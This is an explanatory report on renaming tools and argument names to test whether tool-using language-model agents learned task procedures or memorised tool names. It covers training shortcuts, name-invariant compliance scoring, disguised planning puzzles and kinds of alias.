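# Renaming Tools and Arguments to Test What Language-Model Agents Have Learned

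## Tools, traces and two ways for an agent to succeed

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools in several steps and reading what they return. A tool can be almost any software, such as a search engine, a database query or a program that edits files. Developers train agents on particular sets of tools and often test them on the same tools. An agent that scores well this way may have learned what the task requires or which tool names tend to follow one another. To find out which, researchers can use renaming tests, in which they give the tools new names but leave their behaviour unchanged. These tests depend on the distinction between a procedure and the names of the tools that carry it out.

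### One step of an agent's work

The model can only ask for a tool to be run, and other software runs it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes a cycle in which the developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a call, a structured request that names one tool and gives values for its arguments. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model then writes either another call or a final answer. Researchers use the word "environment" for whatever runs the calls and returns the results.

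The model does not receive the program code behind a tool. Apart from the results, all it has to go on is the tool schema, the text that gives the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide uses a very small one as its example:

| Part of the schema | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `get_horoscope` |
| Description | Get today's horoscope for an astrological sign |
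| Arguments | `sign`: text, required, for instance Taurus |

To use this tool, the model writes the name `get_horoscope` and the value "Taurus" for `sign`. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using models, defines a call as a tool name and a set of arguments that must fit the schema.

Unlike the description, the name only has to identify the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software, recommends names of 1 to 128 characters from a limited character set, unique within each server (a program that offers a set of tools). These rules do not require a name to describe anything. A developer could change `get_horoscope` to `tool_7` in both the schema and the application, and a call for Taurus would return the same horoscope.

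### A trace, and the procedure behind it

An agent's trace is the ordered record of its calls, with their arguments and results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow prescribed procedures, records each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Elkoussy and Perez's tools do integer arithmetic and have deliberately uninformative names. `tool_a_list` returns a list of numbers that depends on a starting value, the seed. `tool_b` multiplies two numbers, adds 11 and keeps the last two digits. `tool_c` triples a number and adds 1, and `tool_d` adds up a list.

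Suppose an agent must fetch a list, pass each odd number to `tool_c` and each even number to `tool_b` (with 2 as the second argument), and add up the results. If the list holds only 21 and 28, a correct trace has four calls. The last column shows the same calls under hospital-style names, which Elkoussy and Perez also supply.

| Position | Call | Result | The same call under hospital-style names |
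|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `tool_a_list(seed=1)` | [21, 28] | `enumerate_patients(intake_seed=1)` |
| 1 | `tool_c(x=21)` | 64 | `normalize_reading(reading=21)` |
| 2 | `tool_b(i=28, j=2)` | 67 | `correlate_signals(channel_a=28, channel_b=2)` |
| 3 | `tool_d(numbers=[64, 67])` | 131 | `accumulate_readings(readings=[64, 67])` |

The procedure is what the two columns of calls have in common: the order, branches, repetitions and flow of data that the task requires, whatever the tools are called. Here the agent must fetch a list before anything else, treat every item once, choose the treatment by whether the item is odd or even, and hand the treated values to the final sum. An agent can get any of these wrong separately. It might skip the second item, or take the wrong branch for 21, or add the raw 28 where it should have added 67. One can describe all of these errors without mentioning a tool's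 name. (`normalize_reading` still triples a number and adds 1, which no hospital would want, but the arithmetic is beside the point.)

A correct final answer is weak evidence that an agent followed the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez report a run in which the agent fetched the numbers 8, 2 and 46, passed each to `tool_b` with 0 as the second argument, and summed the results to 33. Multiplying by 0 removed the effect of the first argument, so `tool_b` returned 11 every time. An agent that passed in the 8 three times would also have got 33. Elkoussy and Perez therefore score the trace as well as the answer. Their compliance score is the weighted share of procedural rules that a trace satisfies, from 0 to 1.

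### How training could reward a name shortcut

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways of training a model to use tools better. The model can imitate recorded examples or learn from feedback on its own attempts. Either method could reward a name shortcut, which is this report's term for choosing a call because its name was frequent at that point in training, and not because of what the tool does.

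Imitation fine-tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is further training on recorded successful traces. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, in which a strong "teacher" model works through tasks in an environment, the developers may filter its traces, and they then train a second model on what remains. Training raises the probability that the second model assigns to whatever the teacher wrote next. If the teacher wrote `tool_c`, predicting `tool_c` counts equally whether the model relied on the tool's description or on how often that string appeared at similar points in earlier traces. If the schemas are identical in every training example, the model can predict the teacher's calls without using them, because text that never varies doesn't help predict the parts that do. As long as the names stay fixed,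 this kind of training neither favors nor penalizes a model that does use the schemas.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task. A program rewards good outcomes or good traces, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, therefore treats the model as a learnable policy, a rule for choosing the next action at each step of a longer process. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded only the final answer and the correct format, and under such a reward a shortcut that reaches the right answer scores as well as a careful reading of the schemas. Elkoussy and Perez also rewarded the trace. Half of their reward was the compliance score, a quarter was the correctness of the answer, and a quarter was closeness to a reference trace. They computed closeness as e^(−d),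 where the distance d grows by 0.5 for a call to the right tool with wrong arguments and by 1 for a call to a different tool. One wrong argument thus lowers this term from 1 to about 0.61, and one wrong tool lowers it to about 0.37. This ranking of errors is reasonable, but the program recognises the right tool by its name, so an agent that produces the name out of habit still gets full credit.

Reinforcement learning discourages such habits when they often lead to wrong calls, but an agent loses very little reward by following a habit that is nearly always right. Of the fifteen task patterns that Elkoussy and Perez used for training, eleven always open with `tool_a`, and the other four can open with either `tool_a` or `tool_c`. "Start with `tool_a`" is therefore a very good rule on those tasks, and an agent can follow it without having read what `tool_a` does.

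Many developers use both methods in turn. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several studies that do so for agents, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent trained this way. Its developers first used imitation to teach it to form calls correctly. They then used reinforcement learning because imitation alone was not enough to teach it when to call a tool, which one to choose, how to recover from an error and when to stop. A shortcut learned in the first stage can persist through the second if the tool names stay the same and the shortcut still leads to reward.

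### Why the score cannot separate the two

Gu and colleagues write an agent's choice as a function of the environment description, the task, the schemas and the observations so far. If the agent has learned what the tools do, which they call semantic learning, its choice depends on the schemas, and a change in them changes the call. An agent that relies on a name shortcut hardly uses the schemas, and would write `tool_c` after an odd number whatever the list of tools contained. Gu and colleagues call this an interface shortcut, a term that also covers habits about the format of calls.

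When both agents get the task with 21 and 28 under the names from training, both write the four calls in the table and answer 131. The compliance score takes every call into account, but the traces are identical, so any score computed from them is the same for both agents. As Gu and colleagues point out, success on the original interface is compatible with either explanation, and a rise in the score after training does not establish which one accounts for it.

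Testing an agent on more tasks of the same kind exposes only some shortcuts. An agent that always makes `tool_c` its second call will fail as soon as a list begins with an even number, so a varied set of tasks will catch it. But an agent may instead have learned to write the string `tool_c` after an odd number and `tool_b` after an even one, without linking either string to its description in the schema. It gets the branch, the order and the repetition right, so it will pass every test of this procedure under the training names. Real agents probably rely on the schemas for some calls and on habit for others, and the score on the training interface does not show the proportions.

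### Names change after training

None of this would matter much if tools kept their names. When the interface is fixed, familiarity with exact names is even an advantage. Anthropic publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and recommends them over a developer's own equivalents because it trained Claude on thousands of successful traces that used those exact schemas. According to Anthropic, Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with a custom tool that did the same thing.

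Yet Anthropic itself has changed such a name. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Text editor tool* page gave the editor's name as `str_replace_editor`, for use with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By 2026 Anthropic had changed it to `str_replace_based_edit_tool`, in an example that uses Claude Opus 5.5. A company that trains its own model can teach it the new name at the same time, but outside developers who trained an agent on the old name can't.

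Other changes go beyond renaming. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several of the tools that agents use to work with its code-hosting service. `get_issue`, `get_issue_comments` and two other tools became a single tool, `issue_read`, with an added argument, `method`, that selects the operation. An agent with a fixed habit of calling `get_issue` would be trying to call a tool that no longer exists. The maintainers merged the tools because the tool list takes up part of the limited text that a model can process at once. When GitHub (2026) similarly merged its project-management tools in January 2026, it cut about 23,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or half of the total.

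Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. Of the tools the servers first offered, developers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn 22.1% by the latest version. These figures don't show how many tools were renamed, because a modified tool may have only a new description and a withdrawn one may have come back under another name. Still, an agent trained on the first versions would find more than half of those tools changed or missing in the latest ones.

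A tool's name can also change when the tool itself doesn't. If two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the Model Context Protocol recommends that an application combining them distinguish the tools, for example by adding a server identifier before each name. A model can therefore receive the same tool under different names in different applications.

The largest change of names comes when developers take an agent into a new field. Lv and colleagues describe a domain shift in which the requests, tools and results all change but the underlying structure of the problem stays the same. For example, a firm might train an agent to fetch a list of invoices, process each one according to its amount and add up the results, and later want it to do the same with hospital readings. The new schemas may be all the agent needs if it learned the procedure and how to match its steps to the schemas,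 but the firm will have to retrain it if it learned the invoice tools' names instead.

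## What renaming changes and what it must leave the same

The firm with the invoice agent can find out what its agent has learned without waiting for a hospital contract. It can rename the invoice tools in a copy of the training environment and run the agent there. The result is informative only if the two environments differ only in names, and names also appear outside the tool list.

### A consistent change of names

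Let s be a table that maps each old name to one new name, its alias. No two tools share an alias, so s is one-to-one on tool names. In the hospital version of the arithmetic tools, s(`tool_c`) is `normalize_reading`. Arguments have their own entries, and the same argument name can have different aliases in different tools. For example, `tool_a` and `tool_b` both take an argument `i`, which becomes `index` for `tool_a` and `primary_id` for `tool_b` in Elkoussy and Perez's example aliases.

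A renaming applies s to the schemas, the task prompt, the reference trace and the scoring rules. Everything else stays the same: what the tools do, how the descriptions explain it, the argument types, the order of the list and the values in the calls. Some of Elkoussy and Perez's prompts instruct the agent to call `tool_a` first. If such a prompt kept the old name while the schemas listed only aliases, even an agent that read everything carefully could fail for reasons unrelated to its training.

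Old names are easy to miss. In *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026), a study of how software finds suitable tools for a request, the researchers gave every tool an opaque name but still had to mask 3,220 mentions of the old names in the documentation, six in the users' requests, and between 610 and 723 in each set of usage examples. When a name was also an ordinary word or number, they masked it only where the text plainly used it as a name, so some brand names may have survived.

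An alias can look much like the old name and still fit the definition. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces only the first word of each tool name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. This is a consistent renaming, but an agent that remembers `vegetation_mask` will have little trouble with it.

The ideal is easy to state. If an agent produces trace t under the old names, it produces s(t) under the new ones, which means the same calls in the same order with the same values, and each name replaced by its alias. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the names don't. The exact version of the ideal is therefore about probabilities:

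P(s(t) | s(c)) = P(t | c)

Here c is everything the agent receives, and s(c) is the same material with the new names. The trace t need not be correct. By this standard, an agent that skips the second item on a list under the old names should also skip it under the new ones.

### What four agents would do

Imagine four agents that all solve the task with 21 and 28 perfectly under the names from training. The first recalls names, the shortcut described earlier. The second compares each instruction in the prompt with the descriptions in the schemas and picks the tool that fits, without tracking much of the task as a whole. The third has learned that odd numbers go to the third tool on the list, or that the tool that takes a list of numbers comes last. The fourth follows the procedure. It tracks which items remain and which branch applies, and uses the schemas to find the tool for each step.

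| Agent | New names only | New names, list reordered | New names, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls names | Calls `tool_c`, which no longer exists | Calls `tool_c`, which no longer exists | Calls old names in the old pattern |
| Reads descriptions | Correct trace | Correct trace | Suitable tool for each step, but may skip an item or lose the order |
| Recalls list positions or argument types | Correct trace | Wrong tool if it relies on position, correct trace if it relies on types | Repeats the old pattern with the new names |
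| Follows the procedure | Correct trace | Correct trace | Correct trace |

New names alone separate only the first agent from the others. Testers can catch an agent that relies on positions by shuffling the tool list. Reliance on argument types is harder to test, because changing the types changes the tools themselves. In this task, `tool_b` takes two numbers, `tool_d` takes a list, and the other two tools take one number each, but one of those two is always called first. An agent could therefore complete the whole task using argument types and call order, without reading a description. It could also copy the aliases from the prompt, if the prompt names a tool for each step.

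Another way to test whether an agent recalls names or reads descriptions is to keep a tool's name and change its description. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a test in which a familiar tool's new description forbids its old use, and a different tool now does the job. An agent that relies on the familiar name instead of reading the descriptions will choose the wrong tool. This is not a renaming in the sense above, since the description has changed.

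### Why arguments get new names too

An agent can pick the right tool from its description and still fill in the arguments from memory. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested for this by giving six models a tool's name without its schema. For each of 300 requests, they sampled ten answers and compared the argument names in each with the model's most frequent set. They measured overlap as the number of names the two sets share divided by the number of distinct names across both, so identical sets score 1. Average overlap ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the models. Without a schema, then, a model tends to use much the same argument names each time, and it may keep using them when a schema lists different ones.

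The habit leads to errors. When Qi and colleagues changed the argument names, two fairly small models got the arguments wrong in 24% to 28% of the calls where they had chosen the right tool. With ordinary schemas, one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, had rates of 14.6% and 17.2% on the two benchmarks that supplied most of the tasks. The comparison is rough because the samples are not identical.

A second reason is that an unchanged argument name can reveal which tool was renamed. If `tool_d` becomes `accumulate_readings` but still takes `numbers`, an agent trained on `tool_d(numbers=...)` can recognize the argument name and may do better than its understanding of the new schema warrants.

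Testers learn more by changing tool names and argument names separately before changing both together. Qi and colleagues test each change separately, but their combined condition also rewrites the tool's description, so a rise in errors in that condition could come from the new description or the new names.

### The layer between the agent and the tools

Nobody has to rewrite the tools to rename them. Gu and colleagues put a thin layer of software between the agent and an existing environment, and it translates in both directions. With the hospital names, one call would go like this:

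1. The layer replaces the old names in the prompt and schemas before the agent receives them.
2. The agent writes `normalize_reading(reading=21)`.
3. The layer looks up both names and sends `tool_c(x=21)` to the environment.
4. The tool returns 64. The layer replaces any old names in the result and passes it on.

The environment receives the same call as it would without renaming, so the tool's behaviour cannot change by accident. A single setting turns the renaming layer on or off.

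Replacing names in running text is the hard part. ALFWorld, a simulated household that Gu and colleagues use, has commands that are ordinary English words, such as `open`, which becomes `unseal`. If an observation mentions an open drawer, a layer that replaces every occurrence of `open` will also alter the description of the room. One name can also contain another. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, `activate` becomes `start` and `deactivate` becomes `stop`, and a program that replaced `activate` first would turn `deactivate` into `destart`. Gu and colleagues list `deactivate` before `activate`, which avoids the problem if the layer makes replacements in that order.

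### When the agent uses an old name

An agent will eventually make a legacy call, such as calling `tool_c` when the schemas now list only `normalize_reading`. The layer has both names, so it could easily translate the call, but the tester has to decide whether it should.

If the layer runs calls that use the old names, an agent that has memorised all of those names gets full marks, and the score no longer measures what the renaming was meant to test. Running these calls does make sense when the aim is to see which names agents prefer. Gu and colleagues measured this with a version of their environments that lists the old and new names side by side as valid.

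In the main experiments, the layer rejects a call that uses an old name and returns an error. The agent can try again, but it has used one of a limited number of steps. When the model has to give its whole answer at once, it cannot retry, so a single old name can make it fail the task.

A third option is to reject the call and add a hint. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent wrote `click` after the command had been renamed `press`. The environment returned "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead," but the agent wrote `click` again. An agent that used the hint could recover by copying the new name from the error message, without consulting the schema. Its final score would then reflect both how well it uses corrections and how well it reads the schema.

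The choice can change scores substantially. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models while varying how the software responded to calls that broke a procedural rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average compliance score was 0.60 when the software let every call run, 0.87 when it blocked rule-breaking calls with a warning, and 0.53 when it ended the run after repeated violations. The violations didn't involve old names, but I expect scores on renaming tests to be similarly sensitive, which would make tests that treat legacy calls differently hard to compare.

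The aliases should also not reuse any of the old names. Swapping `tool_b` and `tool_c` would keep the map one-to-one, but a call using an old name would run the wrong tool without an error, and the tester could not tell an old habit from an ordinary mistake.

### Scoring a trace under new names

A tester who scores the trace as well as the answer has to make sure that the scoring does not depend on the names. AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's framework, shows how this can work. It expresses procedural rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include G, "at every point from here on", and F, "at this point or some later one". The rule G(search → F cite) requires every call to a search tool to be followed at some point by a call to a citation tool. Rules can also cover data, for example by requiring that every number on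 a fetched list go to `tool_b`.

The basic statements inside these rules are checks on the trace. "`tool_b` before `tool_d`" is true if the first call to `tool_b` comes before the first call to `tool_d`, and false if either call is missing. "In order" is true if the named calls appear in the given order, even with other calls in between. For each task, a program derives the rules from the reference trace and sorts them into six layers. Every rule in a layer has the same weight.

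| Layer | What a rule checks | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent called the prescribed tool and not the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2. Prompt arguments | A call contains a value that the prompt supplies | 1.5 |
| 3. Whole sequence | The required calls appear in order | 4 |
| 4. Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| 5. Counts | The agent called a tool the required number of times, or never | 3 |
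| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments match, including values computed on the way | 1 |

The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

The designers chose the weights by judgement. Layers 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later value wrong, and the score would otherwise fall sharply for an agent that did everything else properly.

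In a small example task, the agent must call `tool_a_list` with seed 1, then `tool_b`, then `tool_d`, once each. The table omits layers 1 and 6 to keep it short, which leaves seven rules. In this example, the agent makes the last two calls in the wrong order.

| Rule under the old names | Rule under the new names | Weight | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tool_a_list`, `tool_b`, `tool_d` in order | `enumerate_patients`, `correlate_signals`, `accumulate_readings` in order | 4 | No |
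| `tool_a_list` before `tool_b` | `enumerate_patients` before `correlate_signals` | 3 | Yes |
| `tool_b` before `tool_d` | `correlate_signals` before `accumulate_readings` | 3 | No |
| One call to `tool_a_list` | One call to `enumerate_patients` | 3 | Yes |
| One call to `tool_b` | One call to `correlate_signals` | 3 | Yes |
| One call to `tool_d` | One call to `accumulate_readings` | 3 | Yes |
| `tool_a_list` has `seed=1` | `enumerate_patients` has `intake_seed=1` | 1.5 | Yes |

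The violated rules have a total weight of 7, out of 20.5 for all the rules, so C = 1 − 7/20.5, or about 0.66. If the agent makes the same mistake under the hospital names, the same two rows fail and C is again about 0.66.

These rules use a name only to check whether it equals the name in a call. Because the renaming s is one-to-one, two names are equal after it exactly when they were equal before. Every basic statement therefore keeps its truth value. So does every rule, because operators such as "and", "not" and "at every point" combine those truth values without using names. For any trace t and set of rules G, the compliance score C stays the same: C(s(t), s(G)) = C(t, G). If an agent's score does change after a proper renaming, its new traces must differ from the old ones in more than the renaming, either because of the new names or by chance.

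The equality fails if two tools share an alias. Suppose `tool_b` and `tool_d` both become `process`, and the agent makes all three calls in the right order. The rule that `process` come before `process` is false, because a first call cannot precede itself, and both rules that require one call to `process` fail because there are two. A perfect trace now violates 9 of 20.5 and scores 0.56. (The layer would also have no way to decide which tool to run.)

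A rule that still contains an old name also distorts the score. If the third rule still referred to `tool_b`, no correct trace under the new names could satisfy it, and a perfect agent would get 0.85. The error can also raise an agent's score, because a rule that forbids `tool_c` by its old name is satisfied however often the agent calls `normalize_reading`. AgentLTL also lets users write their own checks, and a check that depended on the spelling of a name, such as the prefix `tool_`, would break the equality too.

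An agent can make a legacy call and still get a perfect compliance score (C = 1). For example, if it first tries `tool_b`, gets an error, and then makes the three correct calls under their new names, it violates none of the seven rules. Testers therefore need to count legacy calls separately.

### Disguised planning puzzles

Researchers were renaming actions to test language models before tool-using agents became common. They usually used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it, the solver has four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), may hold only one block at a time, and may not move a block that has something on top of it. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the four actions attack, succumb, overcome and feast but keeps the rules and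 solutions the same. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty such disguises, some made of ordinary verbs and others of nonsense such as `tltezi`.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks in stages, replacing more of the names with meaningless strings at each stage. They translated its plans back to the original names before checking them, and a plan failed if it used an action name that was not in the renamed puzzle. The model solved 27 of the 40 tasks with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. It attempted a plan every time, so refusals do not explain the drop.

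Stronger models lose less performance when names are changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several such models on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, first with ordinary names and then with random strings for all actions, objects and relations. For comparison, they also ran classical planners, search programs written for such problems. The table shows how many tasks each one solved.

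| Solver | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360 tasks, random names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, ordinary names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |

The planner comes close to the ideal of producing s(t) whenever it would have produced t, because its search doesn't use the names' meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses about 6% of its solved tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 about 41%. Gemini 3 Pro solves four more Blocksworld tasks when they are disguised, but with 45 tasks this may well be chance. The count of solved tasks also doesn't measure effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised versions.

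The old names help for different reasons in these puzzles and in a renaming test for a trained agent. "Stack" and "unstack" help a model because it knows the words from general text, whereas `tool_c` helps only an agent that has seen `tool_c` in training. Misleading replacement names also add a separate difficulty. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses a version of Mystery Blocksworld in which some of the replacements are deliberately deceptive. A model could do worse on it because "feast" suggests the wrong thing, even if the model never depended on "unstack".

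A model may also recognise a puzzle despite the renaming. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure, even with every name replaced. For those, it may have drawn on solutions it knew from training. Across the other four puzzles, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the ordinary names.

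## How sets of alternative names are built

An agent's tools can be renamed with ordinary verbs such as "feast" or strings such as `tltezi`, as in disguised versions of Blocksworld. The choice affects how much of the old name survives, and so how much an agent can rely on memory, as well as how much the new name helps or misleads a model that has never seen either name. The table lists the main kinds of alias, roughly from mild to severe.

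| Kind of alias | How the tester builds it | Example | What the new name offers a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed first word | Replace the first word and keep the rest | `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask` | Almost everything the old name did |
| Synonym alias | Replace the whole name with one of the same meaning | `open` becomes `unseal` | The old meaning in different letters |
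| Domain alias | Borrow a name from a subject area | `tool_c` becomes `normalize_reading` | A meaning, which may not fit the tool |
| Symbol alias | Draw a letter or string without meaning | `k` or `5GOSZE6r` | Nothing |
| Reshuffled identifiers | Keep the same names but assign them differently | An email archive moves from `resource_3` to `resource_1` | Nothing, and the old name now leads to the wrong place |

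The order is only rough. `unseal` is as new as `5GOSZE6r` to an agent that has memorised the exact string `open`. The synonym is milder because the underlying model has learned from general text what "unseal" means.

### Changing only the first word

Each of the 35 tool names in *EO-Gym*, the satellite-image environment, begins with one of ten words, and the renaming rule gives each of these words a fixed replacement. For example, `get` becomes `access`, `compute` becomes `derive`, `analyze` becomes `inspect`, `crop` becomes `clip` and `basic` becomes `simple`. The rest of the tool name and the argument names stay the same. A program can apply such a rule in seconds, but some of the results are not good English, such as `widen_out_optical_image` for `zoom_out_optical_image`.

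The test used a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by imitation on 7,642 traces from the environment. It answered 1,436 new questions, with three attempts at each, first under the original names and then under the new ones.

| Measure | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving a question in one attempt | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Chance of solving it at least once in three attempts | 0.74 | 0.75 |
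| Share of attempts that used every tool in the reference trace | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Number of calls, relative to the reference trace | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| Rate of calls that failed or returned nothing | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The differences are well within the margin of error of about ±0.025 for a single attempt. *EO-Gym* presents the result as evidence that the model has learned what the tools do, not merely memorised their names.

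The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because the first word of these names does little to distinguish one tool from another. Sixteen of the 35 tool names begin with `get` and seven with `compute`. The rest of the name is different for every tool, so an agent that had memorised the endings would only have to copy the new first word from the schema. The agent does seem to have copied it, since reproducing whole names from habit would have caused many more failed calls if the environment rejected the old names. The result therefore rules out memorisation of that crudest kind, but the agent may still have relied on the familiar endings.

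### Synonyms and names from other fields

A synonym alias replaces the whole name, as when Gu and colleagues changed `click` to `press` and `activate` to `start`. It removes the familiar string but keeps the meaning, which makes it a good test of whether an agent depends on the string. But such aliases are hard to produce in large numbers, because few words have more than two or three close synonyms and tools that do similar things share the same ones. For example, `locate_files` would suit both `search_files` and `find_files`. Synonyms also differ slightly in meaning. "Unseal" is close to "open", but it applies only to something that has been sealed.

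Domain aliases are easier to produce, because every field has its own vocabulary for fetching, comparing and adding things up. Elkoussy and Perez built a pool of them for the arithmetic tools in AgentLTL, drawing on finance, healthcare, data science, logistics, genomics, law, software operations and connected devices. Each of the eight tools has its own list of aliases, and the argument names change too.

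| Old name | What the tool does | Number of aliases | Example alias | Change of argument names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tool_a` | Turns a number into one from 1 to 7 | 17 | `verify_checksum` | `i` to `index` |
| `tool_b` | Multiplies two numbers, adds 11, keeps the last two digits | 15 | `cross_reference` | `i`, `j` to `primary_id`, `secondary_id` |
| `tool_c` | Triples a number and adds 1 | 16 | `transform_value` | `x` to `value` |
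| `tool_d` | Adds up a list | 15 | `aggregate_metrics` | `numbers` to `metrics` |
| `tool_a_list` | Returns a list of numbers | 8 | `list_transaction_ids` | `seed` to `batch_seed` |
| `tool_iterations` | Returns how often to repeat a step | 8 | `compute_retry_budget` | `seed` to `execution_seed` |
| `tool_expand` | Lists the points that branch off from a point in a network | 15 | `explore_dependencies` | `node` to `package_id` |
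| `tool_value` | Returns a number for a point in a network | At least 10 | `get_node_weight` | `node` to `node_id` |

That makes at least 104 aliases. Some describe their tools quite well. `aggregate_metrics` is a reasonable name for a tool that adds up a list, and `transform_value` is vague but accurate. Others are misleading. Most programmers would expect `verify_checksum` to report whether data is intact, but the tool it stands for, `tool_a`, returns a number from 1 to 7.

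This renaming replaces meaningless names with meaningful ones, whereas the disguised puzzles replaced meaningful names with meaningless or misleading ones. A model might do better with `aggregate_metrics` than with `tool_d` because the new name gives it a hint, and the hint could hide some of the harm from losing a familiar name. A misleading name such as `verify_checksum` could lower the score, as "feast" could in the puzzles.

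### How many combinations a test covers

Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the pool with a task about patient records, which uses the hospital-style names from the earlier table of traces. Only `enumerate_patients` clearly belongs in a hospital. The other three, `correlate_signals`, `normalize_reading` and `accumulate_readings`, would suit a network of temperature sensors just as well. Elkoussy and Perez do not specify whether a task's aliases must all come from the same field, and the example fits either rule.

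The answer makes a large difference to the number of possible tests. If a program draws an alias for each of the four basic tools independently, the number of combinations is

17 × 15 × 16 × 15 = 61,200

The test with new names has 39 tasks, so it can cover at most 39 of these, or about one in 1,570. If the program instead picked one of the eight fields first and took every alias from it, the 15 to 17 aliases per tool would leave about two for each tool in each field. That would give roughly 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 combinations, and 39 tasks could cover almost a third of them.

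The test covers single names much better than combinations. If every task uses `tool_a` and each of its 17 aliases is equally likely to be drawn, each alias appears 2.3 times on average, and only one or two never appear. The test is therefore a fair sample of how an agent copes with each name by itself, but it includes very few of the combinations that would show how names affect one another. This could matter when two names are easy to confuse. An agent might mix up `normalize_reading` and `accumulate_readings` but have no trouble with either one next to `cross_reference`.

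### Letters, nonsense words and random strings

Symbol aliases avoid the problem of hints, since a meaningless string cannot describe a tool well or badly. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) found a different problem with them in *Lomekwi*, a study of whether models discover useful tools by themselves. In their text game, the model must open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. It can search the doors for keys one at a time, or combine the right two kinds of shard into a machine that produces keys.

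To keep the model from using what it knew about other games, the researchers drew new labels for the doors, keys, shards and machine in every episode. They tried three kinds of label with Claude Opus, using the same 40 game worlds for each.

| Labels | Example | Episodes solved, out of 40 | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | `mifkand` | 24 | The model invented objects and rules |
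| Random letters and digits | `5GOSZE6r` | 0 | The model forgot what it held and named objects that did not exist |
| Single letters | `k` | 26 | None of these |

The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the model responded as if it were playing one. In one episode it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", and it sometimes wrote its own victory messages. With random strings, it failed because it could not copy the labels reliably. Single letters caused neither problem, and Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues used them for all their other experiments.

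The difference between 26 and 24 could easily be chance, so the case for letters over nonsense words rests on the invented objects, not the score. The zero is harder to attribute to chance. Replacing letters with random strings cut the share of solved episodes from 65% to zero, even though the model could not have memorised any of the labels, which were new each time. The labels here stand for objects in a game, not tools, but an agent also has to keep tool names apart and copy them exactly.

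Random strings do not always do this much damage; they only slightly reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance on the planning puzzles of Corrêa and colleagues. One possible reason is that a planning model can reason at length and then write just one plan, whereas the instructions in the door game told the model to think briefly and take one action per turn. A model that has to reproduce `5GOSZE6r` over dozens of turns has many chances to get it wrong. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

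### Reshuffling the same identifiers

The last kind of renaming introduces no new names. Romero and Karypis (2026), in *Wayfinder*, trained a model that advises an office agent which resource to search, such as email, chat or an issue tracker. Each resource has its own search tool, and the tools differ only in the documents they search, so a model trained in a few workplaces could learn that coding questions go to resource A. That habit would earn high rewards in training but fail in an office that keeps its coding discussions somewhere else.

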